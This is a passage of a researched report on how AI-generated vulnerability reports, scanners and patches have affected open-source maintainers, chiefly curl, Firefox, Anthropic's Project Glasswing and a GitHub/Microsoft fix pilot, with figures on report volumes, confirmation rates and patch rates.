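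The fabricated reports became more elaborate. In May 2025, a reporter claimed in *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* to have found an attack on curl's support for HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol that carries web pages. HTTP/3 sends several streams of data over one connection. The reporter said an attacker could make these streams depend on one another in a circle, which would send curl into a loop that corrupted its memory.

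The report included fake debugger output, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of a talk by Stenberg. The output showed curl crashing after overwriting a return address, which tells a program where to continue when a function ends. An attacker who controls that address can often take over the program. The output placed the crash in `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`, a function that did not exist, though its name was plausible because curl uses a library called ngtcp2 for HTTP/3. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on the report. Debugger output used to be good evidence because few people would go to the trouble of forging it, but a language model can write a page of it in seconds.

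That month, curl began asking every reporter whether they had used AI. Stenberg said at the time that the project had not seen a single valid security report made with AI help. After three or four reports, people stopped admitting they had used it. curl also banned people who sent slop, but they could open a new account the next day.

By July 2025, the curl project was getting about two vulnerability reports a week. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) classed about 20% of that year's reports as AI slop, and only about 5% were genuine vulnerabilities. Many of the others were also poor, and he often suspected that AI had played a part. Three or four members of the seven-person security team worked on each report, each spending 30 minutes to three hours. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, or 30 to 240 hours per genuine vulnerability. Some members had only about three hours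 a week for curl, so a single invented flaw could use up their time for the week.

The load grew toward the end of 2025. In his weekly email of December 20, Stenberg counted 12 reports in a week and no confirmed vulnerabilities. Nine more reports arrived the following week, one of which was a real vulnerability. He noted that AI made almost every report longer than necessary, and that one was 736 lines long.

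curl had offered rewards for vulnerabilities since 2019, from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. This bug bounty had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000. But the money also encouraged people to send whatever a chatbot gave them. In earlier years more than 15% of submissions had been real vulnerabilities, and in 2025 the share fell below 5%. Stenberg closed the program at the end of January 2026, so from February 1 a valid report earned nothing. He also blamed people who argued at length that their finding was critical but would not help to fix it.

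AI was already helping curl during this period. In October 2025 the team finished working through 809 possible problems flagged by two AI security tools, ZeroPath and Aisle. Stenberg reported that about 15% were real, and the team fixed them. He said AI-powered tools had also found all three vulnerabilities awaiting publication in mid-December. The people behind ZeroPath and Aisle worked with curl's developers on the results, whereas many people who sent slop had never checked their claims.

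### Better reports, and more of them

Reports became less frequent after the rewards ended, although Stenberg was still receiving some slop in February. The project had also moved its reporting from HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports and rewards, to GitHub, where it hosts its code. Its maintainers soon regretted the move, and Stenberg announced that reporting would return to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards.

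Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, wrote that slop was no longer a problem in the reports that arrived from March, and that 15–16% of them were turning out to be real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. Reports were coming in at about double the 2025 rate, which was more than double the rate in earlier years. Almost all showed signs of AI use.

Ending the rewards may have discouraged some people who sent slop, but it does not explain the large rise in good reports, which probably came from better models. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and more than 85% in 2026.

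Better reports gave the maintainers more work. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that by late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Because a higher share of the reports were valid, the team probably spent less time per real vulnerability than in 2025. But it had far more reports to read and could no longer dismiss so many of them as nonsense.

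According to Stenberg, an average of 43% of reports in 2026 described what the team calls "just a bug", a real mistake that gives an attacker nothing useful. Fixing these bugs improves curl, but because they are reported as security problems, the team has to put other work aside until it knows they are harmless.

Other reports are duplicates. When several people run similar tools on the same code, they find the same flaws and send separate, detailed reports. Maintainers have to read each one closely enough to tell that they already know about the flaw.

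Stenberg has worked on curl full-time since 2019, typically 50 hours a week. In May he was working more than ever and spending almost all his days on vulnerability reports. His wife raised concerns about his hours for the first time, and he also worried about his colleagues. He wrote that the team could ignore the reports, but felt responsible for software that runs on billions of devices.

In mid-June 2026, curl had 18 confirmed vulnerabilities pending for its next release. Stenberg calculated that, including those, the project would publish more CVEs in the first half of the year than in the previous three years combined. By mid-November, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities for the year.

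### The Summer of Bliss

In July 2026 curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports. Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss* that the HackerOne form would close from July 1 to August 3 and that the team would not handle emailed reports either. Ordinary bug reports and code changes on GitHub continued, and customers with paid support contracts kept their service. Stenberg wrote that the team would read about any emergency in August.

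Looking back in *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Within days the maintainers felt relieved, and they returned to reviewing new features and improving documentation. curl assigns its own CVE numbers, and organizations that do so must respond to some critical flaws within 72 hours. Stenberg risked breaking this rule during the pause, but no such case came up. No company bought a support contract to get coverage during the pause. He concluded that commercial users were not worried, though some may not have known about it.

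A quiet month is weak evidence that the pause was safe, because attackers do not announce the flaws they find. Stenberg said he did not yet know whether any attackers had benefited from the pause, but he would be surprised if they had.

The maintainers had feared a flood of saved-up reports in August. Only seven came in the first week, one of which Stenberg had confirmed as a low-severity vulnerability. On August 24 he wrote that neither Mythos nor OpenAI's Codex Security could find anything more in curl. By the next day Aisle had sent 29 reports. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) says that six of them led to CVEs. Fort was writing for Aisle, which has an interest in the comparison, but Stenberg confirmed in early September that most of a long queue of reports had come from the company. To prepare its September release, the team had stopped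 assessing reports a few days beforehand.

The next release, in October, fixed 22 vulnerabilities. The team rated one of them "high", the first to get that rating since the SOCKS5 flaw of 2023, and Stenberg moved the release up by a few weeks to fix it. Most of the reports concern minor flaws, but a team that skimmed them might have missed this one.

Later that month, the project gave up most of its private reporting. Under the policy in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026), anyone who finds a low- or medium-severity flaw must report it publicly on GitHub from October 26. Only high and critical flaws stay private. In recent years the team could quickly rate more than 90% of submissions below "high", so nearly all reports should now be public.

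This lets outsiders help assess a report, find when the flaw first appeared and write the advisory. It should also reduce duplicates, since finders can check whether someone has already reported the same flaw. But attackers can read the reports before a fix exists, which coordinated disclosure was meant to prevent. The curl team accepts that risk for flaws it considers minor. The policy also relies on reporters to judge severity, although they can ask the team privately if unsure. A flaw that is minor in curl may matter more in a particular product, or when an attacker combines it with another.

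### What curl made of the AI scans

In 2026 curl also reviewed batches of findings from AI and security companies, some of which it had asked for. In June, for example, a Trail of Bits engineer working with OpenAI spent a week examining the code and reported 22 issues. The curl team confirmed one as a vulnerability. The others were unclear documentation, ordinary bugs and a few false alarms.

| Scan | Month of report | Findings reported | Vulnerabilities confirmed |
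|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos | May | 5 | 1 |
| Trail of Bits with OpenAI | June | 22 | 1 |
| Aisle | August | 29 | 6 by September 2 |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner | November | 45 | 5 |

Together these scans produced 101 findings, of which at least 13, or about 13%, were confirmed vulnerabilities. That is close to the share among reports from the public, even though specialist companies ran or built these tools. The results don't allow a fair comparison between the tools, because each new scan examined code in which flaws found by earlier scans had already been fixed.

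The Mythos report listed five security vulnerabilities that the model itself had labeled "confirmed". After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, with low severity. Three others were shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, and the last was an ordinary bug. The report also described about 20 bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing. Still, he considers modern AI tools far better at finding flaws than older code analyzers, and other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months.

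OSS Scanner is a free Anthropic service that checks open-source projects that sign up. curl joined around the end of October, and early on November 5 it received an automated email reporting 45 security vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Anthropic's analysis rated one medium and 44 low. curl's team confirmed five, including the medium one, which it downgraded to low. It classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs.

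The change proposed in the remaining finding would have replaced correct code in curl with a version that contained the vulnerability the report warned about.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, gives a different count, in which curl had found that 19 of 34 published OSS Scanner reports were not vulnerabilities. This is probably a partial count of the same batch, because VulnCheck published it on November 9, four days after the email, when curl may not have finished its review. By the final count, curl had rejected 40 of the 45.

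However, 41 of the 45 findings (91%) pointed to a real mistake in the code. The scanner was poor at judging whether an attacker could use those mistakes. Stenberg has seen the same pattern in other reports. In his October 2026 slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, he describes AI as great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding security context. A project with less scrutiny than curl might see a larger share of serious findings.

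### Cheap to generate, slow to assess

Stenberg's slides include an example from Contrast Security, a security company. An AI scan of a business program with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them all would take engineers 1,780 hours and cost about $128,000, before they fixed anything. Reviewing only the 1,000 findings labeled high severity would still take 500 hours.

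According to the slides, the curl team takes hours to days to assess each report, and better reports take longer. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick.

Reports take so long to assess because maintainers often can't judge them from the code alone. Someone has to reproduce the problem, work out whether an attacker could cause it in practice, and check whether the documentation already tells programmers to avoid it. If the flaw is real, the team also has to find out which release introduced it, write an advisory, and keep in touch with the person who found it.

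This weakens the case that AI patches will help defenders much at a project like curl. A model that writes a fix in minutes speeds up a step that was already short, and the hours of assessment remain. Stenberg has worked on curl for almost thirty years, and the project runs about 200 automated jobs on proposed changes. AI patches could save more time at a neglected library, where a volunteer who has just taken over may need days to write a fix and have few tests to check it with.

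The same automated jobs help explain why AI-written code changes have not overwhelmed curl, since nobody needs to read a proposed change until it has passed them. Vulnerability reports are much harder to filter this way. A computer can run a proof-of-concept input and confirm that the program misbehaves, but a person usually has to decide whether an attacker gains anything from it.

Anthropic has a similar shortage of people and says its capacity to validate findings by hand is holding back its work. VulnCheck objects that OSS Scanner shifts this validation to maintainers. But projects choose to join, and Stenberg did not complain about receiving 45 findings at once. He wrote that if curl had not asked for them, other people would probably have found the same flaws and reported them separately.

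### How typical is curl?

curl had an unusually bad time with slop. HackerOne compared it with other open-source projects that paid rewards through the platform, including Ruby, Node and Rails. Over the year before curl's bounty ended, its reports rose sharply while theirs stayed mostly flat or fell slightly. Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the problem, but the other projects paid rewards too. And at his talk in early 2026, an audience member described a 600% increase in reports to a project that had never paid any.

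The better reports that followed reached many more projects. In April, Stenberg asked other developers on the social network Mastodon whether they had noticed the same trend. People from 27 other projects said they had, including the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python and Ruby, which HackerOne had listed among the projects without a meaningful increase. He called the poll unscientific, and people who are struggling are more likely to answer such a question. The replies also lack comparable figures, so they do not show whether, for example, the Linux kernel's developers face as heavy a load as curl's.

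Stenberg says libexpat, ImageMagick and OctoPrint also decided to take a summer break, as curl did. He is on the security teams of a few projects that took no break, and the reports they received barely slowed over the summer, so curl's lull in August was not general.

The Linux Foundation surveyed 234 open-source contributors and maintainers about the code changes people submit, which are a different part of the workload. Zorz (2026) reported in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* that respondents judged about one in four of these changes to be low quality or AI-generated, and close to a third in projects with more than 50 contributors. These figures are respondents' impressions, and the category combines bad code with AI-written code that may be good. The survey also can't confirm curl's experience with vulnerability reports, since curl has had little trouble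 with code changes.

Having more people does not seem to be enough to solve the problem. Slop was most common in large projects, where submissions were also growing fastest and more people complained about slow reviews. Maintainers of these projects worried most about burnout, while those of smaller projects worried most about the quality of AI-assisted code. Three in four maintainers used AI to help check submissions, usually to summarize a change or look for errors in its logic.

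Small projects may receive less slop, but they have fewer people to deal with it. Stenberg said in his talk that the median open-source project has one maintainer. That person has no security team to share the reports with, and often maintains the project in their spare time.

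## How many AI findings have become fixes

The broadest public record of what happens to AI findings comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on April 7, 2026. About 50 partner organizations, including Cisco and Cloudflare, use Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software. Anthropic also scans open-source software and reports the flaws it finds to the maintainers. Outsiders can measure only the open-source work because Anthropic's public figures exclude the partners' own fixes (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026).

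### The figures for May

By May 22, Claude had flagged 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). A candidate is a crash or suspected flaw that nobody has checked yet. Claude rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, with a little help from Anthropic, assessed 1,752 of those, or 28%. They judged 90.6% of the assessed findings valid and confirmed 62.4% as high or critical, so more than a quarter were real but less serious than Claude had estimated.

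By then, Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them (14%). The 530 may include up to 175 flaws that no outside firm had checked, which Anthropic sent because the maintainers had asked for raw findings. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws of this severity.

The patch rate was lower when flaws of all severities were counted. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, listed 1,596 reports to 281 projects and 97 patches, or 6%. Subtracting the severe flaws leaves 1,066 reports of lesser ones, and maintainers had patched only 22 of those, or 2%. Maintainers seem to have worked on the serious flaws first, so the low overall rate partly reflects sensible priorities.

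Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Many reports were less than 90 days old, some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers already had more work than they could handle. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Severe flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure presumably excludes flaws that were still open.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in June that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws. He said there was "something fishy" about the data and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

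Coordinated disclosure gave Anthropic an ordinary reason to withhold details. In the meantime, it publishes a ledger with a hash of each finding, a kind of digital fingerprint. When Anthropic releases a finding, anyone can check it against the hash to confirm that Anthropic didn't write or change the description after publishing the hash. Until then, the hash doesn't help outsiders judge whether the flaw is real.

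### The figures for November

Anthropic (2026) last updated its public dashboard on November 2. The totals below cover all severities, so the comparable May figures are the 1,596 reports and 97 patches, not the 530 and 75.

| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude produced | 37,966 | |
| Candidates that outside firms reviewed | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Findings that the firms confirmed as valid | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
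| Findings that Anthropic reported after this review | 1,862 | 31.0% of those confirmed |
| Findings that Anthropic reported without it | 3,225 | 8.5% of candidates |
| All reports to maintainers, in 680 projects | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 | 71.5% of reports |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 | 12.4% of reports |

Since May, the number of reports had roughly tripled, and the share that led to a patch had doubled from 6% to 12%. But the 629 patches were only 1.7% of all candidates. These figures count fixes that have been released, whether or not they have been installed.

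Most candidates never reached a maintainer, partly because there were too few reviewers. Anthropic had also not passed on 4,147 findings that the firms had reviewed and confirmed. Some were duplicates or flaws the maintainers already knew about, and Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many of the others.

The 94.2% true-positive rate applies only to the 6,376 findings that the firms reviewed. It may not hold for the other 31,590 candidates, especially since Anthropic prioritizes severe flaws, which means the reviewed findings are probably not a random sample. The rate also reflects the firms' judgment, not the maintainers'. A finding counts as a true positive even if someone had already reported the bug, or if the maintainer won't fix it because attackers can't normally reach that code. Some of the findings that curl's team classed as ordinary bugs could therefore count as true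 positives. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one.

### VulnCheck's criticism

VulnCheck examined the same update and called the results "damning". Only 217 entries in Anthropic's ledger were marked "fixed", 15 more than in September, while Claude had produced almost 12,000 new findings. More than 1,650 entries were marked "duplicate", up from two, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419.

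The ledger's count of 217 fixes is too low. Cornelißen compared it with the dashboard and found that the ledger lists only part of the 629 patched flaws. Anthropic withholds the details of a finding until its disclosure window closes, even if a fix is already out, which probably explains most of the gap. When VulnCheck published its September analysis, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), the dashboard showed 421 patches. By that measure, maintainers added 208 patches in about two months, not 15. VulnCheck has also traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic's work, which suggests many more fixes than the ledger shows.

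Maintainers never received 87% of the 37,966 findings, so it is unfair to judge them by comparing the 217 fixes with that total. The comparison is a fairer measure of Project Glasswing as a whole, because an attacker can still find a real flaw that nobody has reported.

Disclosure windows for many recent reports were still open in November, but that can't fully explain why so few findings had been patched, unless a large share of the early reports were duplicates. The 1,596 reports from May were more than five months old by then. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, they would cover only 39% of them.

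Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. The rise in duplicates is therefore not a sign, as VulnCheck thought, that other people were finding and fixing the same flaws while Anthropic held on to them. But it raises a different objection, because Anthropic had already sent many of the duplicates to maintainers. Cornelißen gives Anthropic's October figure for unchecked reports as nearly 5,000, and the November dashboard lists 3,225. The drop is close to the number of new duplicates, so most of them had probably gone out unchecked, leaving maintainers to work out that two reports described one flaw. Other people do sometimes find the same flaws first, however, and Garrity found 18 that projects had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

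VulnCheck's complaint about inflated severity has better support. Among ledger entries that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic answers that maintainers apply project-specific rules that Claude doesn't have when it rates a flaw. It also reports that the outside firms gave 88% of 1,868 findings exactly the same rating as Claude. But those findings all come from the ledger, which includes only findings Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so the comparison probably leaves out many that the firms rejected or downgraded, as they often did in May.

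VulnCheck adds that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 flaws. The low number is hard to interpret, because defenders succeed when maintainers fix a flaw before anyone attacks it.

Both companies have a commercial interest in the argument. Anthropic sells its models and a scanning product based on them. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and, as Cornelißen notes, ended its post by advertising its own products. Cornelißen also runs a small AI scanning service, KIberschutz, which has reported 120 findings to 15 projects, and 80% of them have been fixed. KIberschutz averaged eight reports per project and Anthropic 7.5, so the number of reports a project received from each sender does not explain Anthropic's much lower fix rate. KIberschutz checks every finding and includes evidence that a maintainer can reproduce, which may well help. It may also have picked more responsive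 projects or given them longer to act.

### Reports that nobody has checked

Anthropic responded to the shortage of reviewers by letting projects skip the review. OSS Scanner, the free service that sent curl 45 findings in November, opened on October 8, 2026. According to the launch announcement, quoted in Cornelißen (2026), projects that join receive reports that are "fully model-generated, without human review or triage". Each report explains the suspected flaw and how to reproduce it, and includes a proposed fix if the model has one.

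Maintainers can tell the service which inputs might come from an attacker, how the project rates severity and what kind of patch would be useful (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*). These instructions could reduce the disagreements over severity. An unchecked finding has no 90-day deadline unless Anthropic later validates it. A project can also pause the reports or leave.

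Before the launch, penetration testers, who are paid to test systems by attacking them, examined 97 findings from an early version in 48 projects. They judged 85 good enough to report under Anthropic's usual policy. Another 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was invalid. The curl team confirmed a much smaller share of its findings, five of 45, but nearly all of those 45 were rated low, whereas the testers examined only findings rated high or critical.

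Some maintainers would rather get reports quickly than wait for them to be checked. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, said that Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. An engineer can immediately verify a report that comes with a working exploit.

Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes the service as meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of severe flaws. Many projects can't, so OSS Scanner changes little for them. They still depend on human-reviewed reports, which arrive only as fast as the reviewers can work. Cornelißen argues that the service solves Anthropic's problem, and that whether it solves the maintainers' problem depends on how much time they have.

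SecurityWeek reported in August that Anthropic was also putting $35 million in Claude credits into a fund for open-source security. The grants will support work including patching vulnerabilities in widely used projects and automating scans and patches, according to TNW (2026). But the credits pay for the use of a model, and many projects need people more than computing power.

### Who wrote the Firefox patches

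Mozilla converted its findings into fixes much faster. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 Mythos findings, of which 180 were high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla typically fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, then between 60 and 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Besides the 271 Mythos findings, the April total includes 41 bugs that outsiders reported and 111 that Mozilla found internally with Mythos, other models and older methods such as fuzzing.

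Mozilla's engineers wrote these fixes themselves. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, said in TechCrunch's *How Anthropic’s Mythos has rewritten Firefox’s approach to cybersecurity* that each patch had one engineer who wrote it and another who reviewed it. Mozilla asked AI for a draft each time, but engineers usually couldn't use the code directly and treated it as a model for their own. "We have not found it to be automatable," Grinstead said. Mozilla's *Firefox AI Coding Policy* does let contributors write code with AI tools, as long as a person takes responsibility for the change.

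An earlier batch of fixes followed the same pattern. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic searched Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6 and sent Mozilla 112 reports. These led to 22 confirmed vulnerabilities, 14 of them high severity. Some reports included a candidate patch by Claude. Firefox's engineers said these patches helped them trust the reports, but Mozilla produced the fixes independently.

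The Firefox results are strong evidence that AI can find flaws worth fixing. They offer little support for AI-written patches and may even count against them, because the team still wrote hundreds of fixes by hand despite having good reason to save time. Grinstead was speaking in May, though, and newer models may produce drafts that engineers can use.

Mozilla still has many Firefox vulnerabilities to fix. Firefox 159, released on October 27, fixed 167 vulnerabilities, 108 of them high severity (Security NEXT, *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開*, 2026). In November, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found another 81 and had given Mozilla suggested fixes (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026).

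### Why some organizations fix more

Businesses that scan their own code have also patched flaws quickly. Anthropic reported in May that customers had used its Claude Security product to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. AI probably wrote most of these patches, since the product drafts a fix for each validated finding, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security* page. At the time of the May report, maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects.

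Part of the contrast comes from what each organization counts. Anthropic published no severities for the flaws behind the 2,100 patches, so many could be trivial, and nobody outside the companies involved has checked whether the patches are correct. Anthropic also did not say how many findings the customers had rejected or left open, and Mozilla reports how many bugs it fixed but not how many candidates its system produced, so neither figure can be turned into a rate like Anthropic's 12%.

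Mozilla also defines security bugs broadly. It rates a flaw as high severity based on the type of memory error, without first checking whether an attacker could exploit it. This saves time that curl's team spends on every report, but it makes the totals hard to compare. The number of CVEs also depends on how Mozilla groups bugs. In Firefox 150, it grouped 316 internally found bugs under three CVEs. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each such bug, so its CVE count would have jumped even if its engineers had fixed no more bugs.

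Differences in counting cannot explain everything, because Mozilla also responded quickly to the kind of reports that other projects received. After checking the first few, its engineers told Anthropic to send the rest of the 112 reports in bulk without validating each one, and they fixed most of them in the next release. Unchecked AI reports can therefore lead to quick fixes if the recipients have the time and skill to deal with them.

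Mozilla had far more staff to fix the reported flaws than most projects do. It brought in several engineering teams and treated the first batch as an emergency, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). More than 100 people contributed code to the later effort. A volunteer who maintains a library alone cannot respond in the same way, even if Anthropic sends only seven or eight reports.

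It also helps when a company owns the code it scans, because it can prioritize the fixes and assign people to them. It doesn't have to find a maintainer, convince them that the report is genuine and wait for a reply. Anthropic gives this as the main reason its business customers patched flaws faster than open-source projects did. Firefox is open source, but Mozilla employs engineers to work on it and controls its releases, so in this respect it is more like a company's own code than a volunteer project.

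Good tests and tools probably also matter, although their effect is hard to separate from that of staff. Mozilla built its AI search on its existing fuzzing system, which lets the model run a test case and discard any suspected bug it cannot reproduce. The system also has to remove duplicates, track each bug and get it to the right engineer. Mozilla adjusted the system many times with its developers to make it work, and it warns that other projects would have to build their own version. Even with this system, Mozilla's staff worked long days to keep up.

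## Whether a ready-made patch lightens the reviewer's work

If maintainers have too little time for AI findings, the people who send them could attach a fix to each one. GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, tried this with six open-source projects in 2026, and *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) presents the results. A maintainer of one of the six, the Java networking library Netty, said the bottleneck is no longer finding flaws but fixing them, which depends on maintainers' limited time, according to the Taiwanese news report *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (商傳媒, 2026).

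At curl, by contrast, assessing a report usually takes longer than fixing the flaw. Both accounts may be accurate, because a patch saves a project only the time it would have spent writing one.

### What a patch leaves to do

The maintainer still has to confirm that the flaw exists. A patch is not evidence that it does, because a model can write a clean fix for code that was never broken. For one of the 45 findings that Anthropic's scanner sent to curl, the proposed patch would have introduced the vulnerability it was supposed to remove.

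The maintainer also needs to understand the vulnerability's cause to tell whether the patch is in the right place. A supplied patch might even make this harder, because the maintainer sees the model's diagnosis before forming their own. The accompanying explanation may also be short. *Automated vs. Human Security Patching Patterns in Pull Requests* (Wang, Do and Jermier, 2025) compared security changes that projects had accepted. Descriptions averaged about 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words) for people's changes and about 180 for AI agents' changes. The human sample was small, at 169 changes.

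Somebody who knows how people use the software also has to judge the patch's side effects. Existing tests may not reveal them, as happened with the AI patch for PHP's range() function.

The maintainer should also look for related flaws. Trail of Bits' *Issues found*, a public list from the Patch the Planet project, has four entries in which PostgreSQL database traffic stops Scapy, a network analysis tool, from capturing further traffic. Each entry has its own proposed fix. They may be four separate flaws or one flaw the AI found four times, and a maintainer has to work out which before merging anything. One change in shared code might fix all four.

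Finally, the project's maintainers will have to keep the patch working for years and explain it if it fails. They can usually ask a human contributor to explain the approach. But many people who submit AI-found flaws can't answer follow-up questions, Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) said in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). Neil (2026), an open-source maintainer, now receives more vulnerability reports than ever, often with AI-written fixes attached, and suspects that many outside contributors are using AI to improve their standing on GitHub. Such contributors may not stay around to help if a patch causes trouble.

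### How much time a patch saves

Suppose a team has 60 hours a month for security reports, and each report takes six hours to assess and two hours to fix. The team can handle 7.5 reports a month. A patch supplied with the report still has to be reviewed, and if that takes 1.5 hours, the team saves half an hour per report and can handle eight. It could handle 10 if fixes took no time.

| Situation | Hours to assess a report | Hours to write or review the fix | Reports per month |
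|---|---|---|---|
| The team writes every fix | 6 | 2 | 7.5 |
| Fixes take no time | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| The team reviews a supplied patch | 6 | 1.5 | 8 |
| The team has to replace 40% of supplied patches | 6 | 2.3 | 7.2 |
| The team writes every fix, but better evidence halves assessment | 3 | 2 | 12 |

With these invented numbers, halving the six hours of assessment helps the team more than eliminating the work on fixes. A report with a working exploit and a clear account of who could use it may therefore help this team more than a report with a patch.

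A ready-made patch could lighten the work of maintaining a neglected library. If a new volunteer needs two hours to assess a report and six to write a fix, a supplied patch that takes 1.5 hours to review would raise the number of reports they could handle in 60 hours from 7.5 to about 17.

Patch quality also matters, because a team that reviews a patch, rejects it and then writes its own spends 3.5 hours instead of two. In this example, the team loses time overall if it has to replace more than a quarter of the supplied patches. At PVBench's false discovery rate of about 40%, it would handle fewer reports than it would without supplied patches. If the team overlooked the mistakes, it would release faulty fixes, even though it might seem to be doing better.

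The example also assumes that every report leads to a fix. If only one in five did, the supplied patches would raise the team's total from 9.4 reports a month to just 9.5.

Real assessment times vary a lot. A maintainer of ImageMagick, a program for editing and converting images, told the pilot's organizers that reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour before work on a fix could start. curl's team could spend up to 12 hours on one. If assessment took one hour and fixing took two, good patches would let the imaginary team handle 24 reports a month instead of 20.

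### The GitHub and Microsoft pilot

The pilot used Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* system, codenamed MDASH, in which several AI agents look for flaws, check one another's findings and try to prove the flaws are real. It scanned Netty, ImageMagick, the web server Caddy, the web framework Express, and two AI tools, AutoGPT and FastMCP. The scans produced thousands of raw findings, and the projects received 99 private reports.

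According to 商傳媒, the organizers got from one number to the other by having GitHub's security team remove duplicates and then having seven Microsoft researchers confirm each remaining problem by hand. The researchers also worked out a specific fix to send with each report. Their part took about two days per project. With 16 or 17 reports per project, that is about an hour of work per report if one person did it, or nearly seven hours of combined work if all seven did.

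By November 15, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws and released 14 of the fixes. About 56% of the pilot's reports had therefore led to a fix, compared with 12% of Anthropic's open-source reports by November, even though the pilot sent each project about twice as many reports on average. Some of Anthropic's reports also included patches, so the patches alone probably don't explain the difference. The six projects in the pilot had all received support from GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund, which may have left them better prepared. A person had checked every report in the pilot, and every report included a suggested fix, so the results can't show how much either one helped.

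Maintainers fixed the 55 flaws, but they may have written some of the fixes themselves. Elsewhere, in the first week of Patch the Planet, maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web programs, wrote and merged eight fixes from private reports, according to a Trail of Bits log (2026). Mozilla's engineers likewise treated AI patches for Firefox as drafts to learn from. A rejected patch can still save time if it helps the maintainer understand the problem, though less than the full two hours in the example.

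Microsoft had a similar success rate with the Linux kernel, where 59 reports led to 38 merged fixes and 33 CVEs (Zhang, 2026, *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*). Patch the Planet's rate is lower when measured against all its findings. It now lists 2,036 potential bugs in 70 projects, which have merged fixes for 466 of them (23%), although the share of patches accepted is still 69%.

Filtering can also discard real flaws. An earlier version of MDASH missed 52 of the 1,507 known vulnerabilities in the CyberGym test, including ten that it had found but dismissed as false alarms. That is a small loss on a test where every case is real. In the pilot, however, nobody outside the two companies can tell how many of the thousands of findings that the projects never saw were real flaws.

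### Security changes submitted by AI agents

A larger body of evidence comes from AIDev, a public collection of code changes that AI agents have submitted on GitHub. The five agents are OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot, Claude Code, Devin and Cursor. Two groups of researchers looked for security-related changes among the same 33,596, all from projects with at least 100 stars (a rough sign of popularity).

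In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) checked candidates by hand and found 1,293 such changes. They compared these changes with the agents' other changes and with changes people made in some of the same projects.

| Type of change | Share accepted, of those decided | Median time until decision |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' security changes | 61.5% | 3.9 hours |
| Agents' other changes | 77.3% | 7 minutes |
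| People's security changes | 79.2% | 7.0 hours |
| People's other changes | 83.5% | 4.4 hours |

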